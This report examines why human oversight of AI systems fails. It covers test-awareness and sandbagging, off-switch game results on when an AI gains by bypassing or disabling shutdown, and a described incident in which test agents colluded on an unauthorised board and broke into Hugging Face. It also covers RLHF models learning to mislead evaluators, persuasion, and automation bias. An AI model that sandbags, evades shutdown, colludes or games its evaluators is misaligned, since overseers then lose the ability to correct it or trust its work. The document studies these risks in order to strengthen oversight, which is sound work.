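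Tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is, and an overseer often cannot tell which. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research could not complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's awareness of being tested made the results too hard to interpret. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic stated in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging.

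More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI builds some from real conversations with the users' identities removed, but it has to simulate the replies from software tools, and inconsistencies in those replies can reveal that the conversation is a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also describes monitoring models during training and real use. Monitoring real use avoids the need for an artificial test, but overseers can then find harm only after it has happened.

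### The off-switch game

A capable system might prevent its own shutdown. A system with almost any goal has a reason to do so, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a system would choose to leave its off switch working.

In one game, a robot is considering an action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human can allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot wants whatever is best for her but, unlike her, is unsure whether the action is good.

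Suppose an AI's proposed action has a 0.9 probability of being worth 10 points to a human and a 0.1 probability of being worth −20, while switching the AI off is worth 0. Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 points on average. If the AI waits for the human to decide, and she never errs, she will allow the good action and stop the bad one, which yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average.

If she errs at rate *e*, she stops a good action or allows a bad one with that probability. Waiting then yields

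0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e.

This is more than 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%.

| What the robot does | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never errs | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Waits for a human who errs 10% of the time | 9 | −2 | 7.9 |
| Waits for a human who errs 20% of the time | 8 | −4 | 6.8 |

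Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never does worse by waiting for a perfectly rational human to decide than by acting without her or switching itself off, and that it does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting helps because her decision gives the robot information it lacks, so a robot that is surer of itself has less to gain. If it gives the good outcome a probability of 99%, waiting is better only if she errs less than 2% of the time. If it is certain, any chance that she errs is a reason to bypass her.

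A robot would sometimes be right not to let a human switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But the same reasoning applies to an adult overseer who cannot judge a more capable system's work. As the capability gap grows, she makes more mistakes, and even a system whose only goal is to help her has less reason to let her stop it.

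Of the 11 points that multiply *e*, 9 come from the overseer stopping good actions and 2 from her allowing bad ones. If she approves everything, the robot gets 7 points whether it waits for her or acts at once, so it has no reason to bypass her. A system that always asks permission may therefore have an overseer who never prevents any harm.

Designers might respond by making the robot more uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also warn that if the robot could learn what the human wants in some other way, it might disable the switch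 before gathering that information and deciding what to do.

The game's most important assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. If training gives a system some other goal, it gains nothing from the human's judgement, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to wait for the human's decision.

### When the human sees less than the AI

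In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side information the other lacks. In this version, an AI with the same goal as a perfectly rational human may still do best by acting without giving her the chance to switch it off.

In their example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code written for one version or the other, and only it knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

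| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses and they score 0. On version 2.0, running it is worth either −1 or 5, which averages 2, so she agrees. Over all four cases, they average (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1 point.

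They do better if the assistant runs version 1.0 code without asking, since it can do little harm, and asks only about version 2.0 code. She then knows from the request that the code is for version 2.0, and she agrees only if she has that version. They average (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 points.

If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could make the right choice every time, and they would average 2 points. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI that can report everything it has observed can always defer to such a human without loss. More limited communication can make an AI defer less.

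Giving the human more information can also make the AI defer less. In a second example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely kinds of code:

| Her computer | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only if she has version 2.0, and they average 1 point. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run code A without asking and ask only about code B. She can then infer from a request that the code is B, so she agrees if she has version 1.1 or 2.0 and refuses if she has 1.0. They average 1.33 points, compared with 1.17 if the assistant always asked. This plan would not work if she saw only the first digit, because she could not tell version 1.0 from 1.1.

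In this model, giving the human better information never makes the best possible result worse, but it can lead the AI to ask her permission less often. How often an AI asks permission is therefore a poor measure of how well oversight is working.

Garber and colleagues also show that an AI that has observed everything the human has observed never needs to ask her. However, the AI may still not know what she wants, so she can be worth consulting even when it has seen all her files.

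All these results assume that the two sides want the same thing, that asking uses no time or other resources, and that they make only one decision. An overseer who doubts the first assumption may prefer an AI that always asks. In the file-deletion example, always asking would lower the average score by 0.75 points. That loss is worth accepting if there is even a 1% chance that the AI has other goals and would do 100 points of damage that asking could prevent.

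### More changes than people can read

An overseer with the skill to judge a change and the power to reject it may still lack the time to review it. Suppose a team can read 50 changes to a program each day, 2% of changes contain a flaw, and readers catch 70% of the flaws in what they read. When developers submit 50 changes a day, one is flawed on average, and 0.3 flaws a day go undetected. When AI agents raise the number to 500, ten are flawed on average. The team still reads only 50 changes and catches 0.7 flaws, so 9.3 go undetected. A tenfold increase in changes therefore produces a 31-fold increase in undetected flaws.

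Better code would help, but it would have to be much better. Even if the share of flawed changes fell from 2% to 0.2%, about 0.93 flaws a day would escape, three times as many as at the start. Choosing which changes to read can also help. If a tool picked 50 changes that contained half of all the flaws, the team would catch 3.5 of the ten and miss 6.5.

Public records show some signs of this pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined changes to open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. The amount of code that a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183% between the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the three quarters up to June 2026.

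The share of changes that another person reviewed fell less than the volume problem might suggest, staying near 80% for changes without detectable AI use. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but this gap disappeared when each contributor counted equally. For 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, the share fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to around 40% among projects that were active throughout.

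These rates are much higher than in the study of popular repositories, where 84% of agents' changes had no recorded human review. That study counted changes that agents proposed, whereas most of the changes here came from people who had used AI.

A recorded review may also involve much less reading than it once did. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Contributors were submitting almost three times as much code, so reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, but over more code. This comparison is rough because the figures cover different groups of changes. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code had improved or that reviewers had asked an AI system about it instead.

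Statements from AI companies suggest that some of their staff have gone further. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all say that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code. Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that his colleagues increasingly depend on models even to perceive what is going on. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, said that staff have little choice but to use one copy of Astra to read another's output. He added that people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier.

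These remarks, which Bodkin and colleagues collected, are personal impressions and may not be typical. The companies publish how much work AI does and how often people intervene, but not how well their staff understand the results. Anthropic's prediction depends on people holding up the work until they have reviewed it. Judging by the open-source figures, work may instead continue at full speed while each line gets less attention.

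### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) states that OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

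An independent investigation published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. At ten seconds per item, a person would need about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, to read all the messages and files. An automatic monitor could have read them much faster, but only if it had access to the board.

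METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Kumari similarly reports that they became focused on solving the test and tried to get information about it. Knowing they were in a test evidently did not make them behave well. The test also exposed outsiders to its risks, although protecting outsiders is much of the reason for testing a system before release.

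OpenAI ran both the agents and the test, so it could presumably have stopped the attack on the first day if it had known what was happening. Once it knew, it had a great deal of power over its models but could not undo the break-in. According to *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

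## How human judgement of AI output goes wrong

An overseer's power to reject an AI system's work doesn't protect anyone if she approves work that is wrong. The system's training may have shaped the work to win her approval, she may have stopped checking, or she may lack the skill to check because AI systems now do the work that would have taught her. These problems often occur together but need different remedies. Paying an overseer to take more care might help if she has stopped checking, but it won't give her a skill she lacks.

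### Training that rewards approval

Lang and colleagues' theory predicts that raters who see only a log can teach a system to look better than it is. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in people who could see a model's whole answer but had little time to judge it. They used two models with about 7 billion weights each, small by current standards.

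In the question-answering task, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an answer and argued for it. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. She could consult the passage, but reading all of it would take about 15 minutes, so she had to search it for evidence. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle, and the evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct. She could write tests and run the program on them.

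The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to evaluate answers, and ten students with Python experience to evaluate programs. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements. They did not know whether they were judging the original model or the one trained on approval.

None of the three reward signals was meant to encourage deception. Two were reward models for question answering, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in the same task and the other on user preferences from Chatbot Arena. The third, for programming, rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its puzzle, because evaluators in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests of their own. To count as correct, a program had to pass all the tests for its puzzle, 34 on average.

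After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but the models were hardly more accurate.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Question answering, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
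| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain the result. The effect was also widespread rather than confined to a few gullible people, since more than 70% of the question-answering evaluators and nine of the ten programmers made more errors after the model was trained.

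The trained models had become better at defending wrong work. The original question-answering model often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence when its answer was wrong. The trained model argued consistently, and people found its invented or selective evidence more convincing. The trained model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on a few tests, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the mistake easy to find.

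Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers instead of human approval. Those models became more accurate, and people's false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that rewarding approval caused most of the harm. But Kirchner and colleagues found with mathematics that rewarding correctness does not guarantee that people can judge the results.

A probe on the activations of the models trained for approval did about as well as guessing. The same method had scored 0.993 out of 1 at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to plant flaws. A detector that works on deliberately trained deception may therefore fail on misleading answers that arise from ordinary training. One possible explanation is that the models trained for approval did not represent their wrong answers as wrong, so there was no sign of deceit to find.

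Suppose that half of a model's 1,000 answers are right and that judges accept 70% of the right ones. If the judges' false positive rate is 41.0%, they accept 350 right answers and 205 wrong ones, so 37% of the accepted answers are wrong. If that rate rises to 65.1%, they accept about 326 wrong answers, and 48% of the accepted answers are wrong. The model's accuracy has not changed, but its approval rate has risen from 56% to 68%, so a developer who tracked approval would record an improvement.

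Newer models can also learn to win approval at the expense of accuracy, as one did in 2026 when Kenton and colleagues trained it with an AI judge. People also still accept well-presented errors. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people assess several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features such as fluency and accepted well-written errors as credible. Neither study measured how much current training raises a human judge's false positive rate. The percentages from 2024 are a poor guide to that, because they come from small models and hurried judges.

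### Persuading people and misleading them

Current models are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

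The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place, but they still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

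The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Normally it answered almost at once with 294 words, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. Its longer, faster answers let it make about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under the restriction. The human and AI groups that made more claims were more persuasive.

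The last experiment measured behaviour by letting people donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

Evidence that an AI persuaded people does not show that it misled them. Persuading people means changing their minds, which misleads them only if it gives them a false belief. A system that persuades a doctor to abandon a wrong diagnosis has helped her, and many policy questions have no correct answer to be misled about.

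An overseer needs to know whether persuasive skill helps wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose half of a system's answers are right, and she accepts 40% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. A third of the answers she accepts are then wrong. If better arguments double both rates, she accepts twice as many wrong answers, but they still make up a third of the total she accepts. If better arguments double only the rate for wrong answers, half of the answers she accepts are wrong. The experiment by Wen and colleagues was closer to the second case. With the task-specific reward, acceptance of wrong answers rose by 24 points, while overall approval rose by only 6 points.

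Some evidence suggests that truth has an advantage in debate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuaded people more when arguing for positions that matched the models' prior beliefs. This is consistent with the assumption, on which debate depends, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the questions were subjective, and a model's prior beliefs can be false.

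Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). An overseer could do better than these participants because she can look things up and has a duty to. Still, if she faced 37 claims in 14 minutes, she would have less than 23 seconds to check each one.

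When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an overseer who approved a release at the end of the conversation would have done so before the effect faded.

### When overseers stop checking

People also accept wrong output that has not been optimized to convince them. Automation bias causes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice despite having evidence against it.

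Trusting a machine that is usually right saves effort, but people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

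Reviewers miss more faults when faults are rare, partly because they get bored and partly because people who expect to find nothing give up sooner. But even an attentive reviewer has reason to discount a doubtful sign when faults are rare. Suppose an oddity appears in 60% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. An output with the oddity has an 86% chance of being faulty if half of all outputs are faulty, but only a 6% chance if one in a hundred is. A reviewer who ignores the oddity in the second case will usually be right, but she will miss every fault that has no other sign.

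A more reliable system can still be safer overall. At the miss rates in Wolfe's experiment, cutting faults from 10% of outputs to 1% would reduce the number missed from 16 per 1,000 outputs to 3. Problems arise when the few remaining faults are very harmful, or when the overseer stays relaxed after the system moves to work it does less well. A reviewer who receives more changes than she can read has a further reason to trust the system instead of checking its work.

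People who use chatbots can stop reasoning for themselves, as well as stop watching for errors. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while keeping control of the rest.

In three experiments, 1,372 people solved puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, and did so on more than half the puzzles. It had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, participants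 with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without one when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when their answers were wrong.

Relying on such a chatbot can be sensible for someone who just wants to solve puzzles. If it is right with probability *q*, and still raises accuracy by 25 points when right and lowers it by 15 points when wrong, access to it changes average accuracy by 25*q* − 15(1 − *q*) points, which is a gain whenever *q* is above 37.5%. But an overseer needs to catch the cases in which the system is wrong, and in those cases people did worse than they would have done without the chatbot.

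Overseers who cannot judge a piece of work should say so. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less likely to admit this. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their chatbot nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without the chatbot and 6% of the time with it. In a later experiment, access to the chatbot reduced correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Showing people the advice when they had not asked for it had a similar effect on their willingness to decline.

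Sensible delegation may still explain these results. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, since the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that, and someone who expects a chatbot to know about films has a reason to use its answer. The experiments are stronger evidence for the narrower claim that a fluent answer was enough to make people confident about something they could not check. An overseer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that she has grounds for it.

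Relying on AI can also make it harder to stop. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) collects accounts from software engineering students. One student used AI for the parts of a project they knew least about, including the databases. The AI changed so many things at once that the student could not tell whether it was on the right track, and the program never worked as intended. Two others who got stuck asked AI for more help instead of repairing their own understanding. These individual accounts do not show how common the pattern is, but they suggest how an overseer who stops checking AI output may later be unable to check it.

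### Bainbridge's argument and the loss of skill

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who was once expert may be a beginner again after years of watching a screen. The operator will also need more skill than usual when taking over, because something has already gone wrong.

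Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant had learned their skills by running it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something close to her point about successors. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly, more than half with at least seven years of coding experience. Each had 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

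The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67% (InfoQ, 2026), a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = .010). The AI group was not significantly faster. The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on questions about reading code. Debugging is among the skills an overseer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them.

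People's scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Four people who had it write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four who repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. But these groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been better learners to begin with.

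The experiment supports Bainbridge's claim that people who delegate work fail to acquire the skills to supervise it, at least over one hour. However, participants were told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to stop and learn, and the quiz did not involve reviewing an AI's work on a real project. The experiment also did not test whether people lose skills they already have. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study on this question, in which doctors who used AI during endoscopy became worse at diagnosis without it.

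Evidence from education suggests the same thing but is harder to interpret. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who had access to generative AI spent less time on mathematics problems and retained less knowledge. Calculators and spreadsheets did not have this effect, perhaps because they left the reasoning to the student. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why such comparisons can mislead. In one dataset, students did much better on assignments for which they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, timing and stakes, so the gap does not show AI's effect on learning.

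Losing a skill doesn't always weaken oversight. Most programmers can't write the machine code that runs on their computers, but they manage because compilers produce it very reliably. The skills worth protecting are those overseers need to find faults that no dependable tool will find for them.

### What improves checking

Accountability can reduce automation bias. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people using an automated aid made fewer errors when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

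Small payments also helped in the experiments on film questions, but only partly. In one, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for each right answer, deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, and reminded them of this before every question. Among people who could consult the chatbot, correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. People without it got 27% or 28% right with or without payments, so the payments recovered about a third of the loss. They worked at least partly by making people consult the chatbot less, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Shaw and Nave likewise found that payments and immediate feedback improved performance but did not stop wrong advice from lowering accuracy.

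Explanations alone do not reliably reduce overreliance, but some designs that change what the overseer sees, and when, do better. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested "cognitive forcing" designs, one of which makes people record their own decision before they see the AI's suggestion. In decisions about nutrition, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did. However, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction might well remove them.

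*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists other remedies that researchers have tested, including answers that express uncertainty and descriptions of the kinds of cases in which a system tends to fail. An overseer can use such descriptions to decide which outputs to check. Suppose she has time to check 20 of 100 outputs, ten of which are faulty. If she chose at random, she would examine two of the faulty ones on average. If she knew that eight of the ten were in a particular group of 20, she could check that group and examine all eight. Expressions of uncertainty are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones.

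Practice can maintain skills and make rare errors feel less rare. Bainbridge suggested that operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Airport security uses software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags, so that screeners see far more threats than passengers bring. An organisation could similarly plant known faults among the AI outputs its reviewers check and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure how often reviewers miss faults. A reviewer who catches 40 of 50 planted faults has a miss rate of about 20% for faults like those.

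Faults in the work of a model trained on approval may be quite different from those planted to test reviewers. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the programming evaluators often began by looking for code that would fail on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer mistakes of that kind. A reviewer could therefore catch ordinary planted faults and still miss most of the faults that remain after such training. Planting wrong answers from the trained model would be a fairer test, but someone must first establish that those answers are wrong, using a more reliable method than the reviewer's own judgement.

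## How institutions oversee those who know more, and what carries over to AI

People have long supervised others who know more than they do. Hospital boards oversee surgeons, shareholders oversee managers, and legislators oversee central bankers, usually without being able to do the job themselves. These overseers rely on contracts, second opinions, qualifications, inspections and the power to dismiss people. An overseer can use these methods without matching the expert's ability, but the methods depend on other assumptions that may not hold for an AI system.

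### The principal–agent problem

Economists call someone who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent, whether or not AI is involved. The principal–agent problem arises because the agent usually knows things the principal does not and may want something different. In the United Nations University's *When Everyone Can See Everything, Who Actually Understands Anything?* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala traces the problem to Adam Smith, who noted in 1776 that managers would not watch over other people's money as carefully as owners would.

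The agent can conceal information or an action. A mechanic may know that a car does not need a new gearbox, which is hidden information, and the customer may be unable to tell whether he checked the brakes, which is a hidden action.

One remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. Suppose a factory owner cannot see whether her manager maintains the machines, but can see whether one breaks down. Careful maintenance takes effort that the manager values at £3,000 a year and raises the chance of a year without breakdowns from 60% to 90%. If she pays him a bonus *b* for such a year, he can expect 0.9*b* − 3,000 if he takes care and 0.6*b* if he doesn't, so the bonus must be at least £10,000 for him to take care. If care raised the chance only from 87% to 90%, it would have to be at least £100,000. Paying for results becomes expensive when results reveal little about what the agent did.

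A warranty can reveal hidden information. A seller who knows that his machines are faulty would lose money by promising free repairs, so the promise is evidence that the machines are sound.

Training an AI system on ratings resembles paying a bonus, because both reward visible results. Developers can also change a system's dispositions instead of rewarding it for acting against them. But if raters see only a log, training rewards work that looks good in the log, as Lang and colleagues showed. Warranties carry over less well. A company can accept liability for its model's mistakes, but the model has nothing of its own to pledge. The threat of dismissal restrains a manager who wants to keep his job, but a model might not care about being replaced, or might care enough to resist it.

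Principal–agent theory attributes the principal's difficulty mainly to a lack of information. Marwala argues that AI monitoring can give owners and managers the same data without giving them the same understanding. A data scientist, a board member and a regulator may draw very different conclusions from the same dashboard. More data can therefore remove an information asymmetry but leave a capability asymmetry.

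### The novice–expert problem

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust without becoming an expert herself. The philosopher John Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in an expert blind because she does not share the expert's reasons. Goldman replies that she can still have reasons to think that one expert has better grounds than the other. He discusses five sources of such evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, ratings and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past track records.

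Goldman calls a claim esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can. Experts' arguments usually depend on esoteric claims, so a novice can seldom accept a conclusion based on the argument itself. But she can notice when one expert in a debate answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, in which case the first probably knows more. Quick, polished answers are a much weaker sign of knowledge, since a witness can be coached to give them.

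AI systems are fast and fluent whether they are right or wrong, so speed and fluency are nearly useless as signs of accuracy. Unanswered objections are also less informative, because a system that can invent a rebuttal in seconds never has to leave an objection unanswered. Debate between AI systems therefore works better when the judge can check some of the claims herself.

**Agreement.** Goldman uses probability theory to show when a second opinion adds support. Suppose experts X and Y both assert a claim H. The strength of this evidence is the probability that both would assert H if it were true, divided by the probability that both would assert it if it were false. This ratio equals

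[P(X asserts H | H) / P(X asserts H | not H)] × [P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, H) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, not H)].

The first bracket measures the support from X alone, and the second measures what Y adds. If Y always repeats what X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y follows X only 40% of the time, provided Y is no more likely to follow X when X is right than when X is wrong.

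Suppose a novice thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that a particular expert is right 80% of the time. If the expert says the claim is true, the novice's probability rises to 80%. Agreement from a second, equally reliable and independent expert would raise it to 94%, but agreement from someone who repeats whatever the first expert says would leave it at 80%.

Copies of an AI model fall between these cases, because a model's answers usually involve some randomness. Suppose a second copy agrees with the first 95% of the time when the first is right and 80% of the time when it is wrong. Agreement raises the novice's probability that the first copy is right only from 80% to about 83%. Comparing copies protects somewhat against random slips but very little against mistakes that the copies share.

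Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower who chose carefully whom to follow may be an exception to the principle. If ten hospitals separately test several diagnostic models and all choose the same one, their choices are evidence that it is reliable, even though the ten installed copies will make the same mistakes. That evidence comes from the hospitals' tests, so running an eleventh copy would not add to it.

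**Ratings and credentials.** Credentials also rely on other experts to judge whether someone has mastered a field's methods and basic facts. They are useful partly because people who have one skill in a field tend to have related ones. Examiners can assume that a doctor who recognises a rare disease also knows not to prescribe ten times the normal dose. AI systems' abilities are more uneven, so a high score on a medical exam is weaker evidence of their other medical abilities. A model that recognises it is being examined may also behave differently elsewhere.

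Companies can also earn credentials. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, according to Bodkin and colleagues. These certificates show that auditors found suitable management processes, but the standard does not cover how well staff understand what they build.

Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A novice who knows who paid for a study can adjust her trust to allow for the funder's interests, without understanding the chemistry.

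An AI system earns no fee, but its developer has commercial interests, and training can favour answers that please users. A novice would struggle to correct for this by consulting another system, because developers commonly train those on human approval too. Goldman warns that a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they consult will have it too.

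Goldman thinks **track records** may be a novice's best evidence of expertise. In his example, ordinary people in 2000 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right demonstrates expertise even to people who could not have made them.

AI systems can build track records faster than people because many copies can work at once. A model's weights also stay the same until someone changes them, whereas a surgeon may tire or lose skill.

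Updating a model makes its track record much less informative. The new version may do better at most tasks and worse at some that nobody has thought to test. For example, GPT-6 Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, but its reasoning was harder to monitor. An overseer can rebuild part of the record by running the new version on the old tasks, unless the answers have since entered its training data. Even an unchanged model's record covers only tasks whose results people could check. Years of accurate weather forecasts would not show that a model gives good advice about a climate treaty.

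### Authority under radical capability asymmetry

Rost asks whether people could legitimately give political authority to an AI system far more capable than any human institution. The hypothetical system has a limited mandate, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. People can override it and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes that it at least tries to do its job, so the argument does not depend on a hostile AI.

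Oversight of AI can be compared with oversight of existing expert institutions, such as central banks. A central bank publishes minutes, its officials testify before legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. If the minutes are uninformative, the other two checks can still work. But they work because legislators, with help from staff economists, can see whether the bank is meeting its inflation target and assess its explanations.

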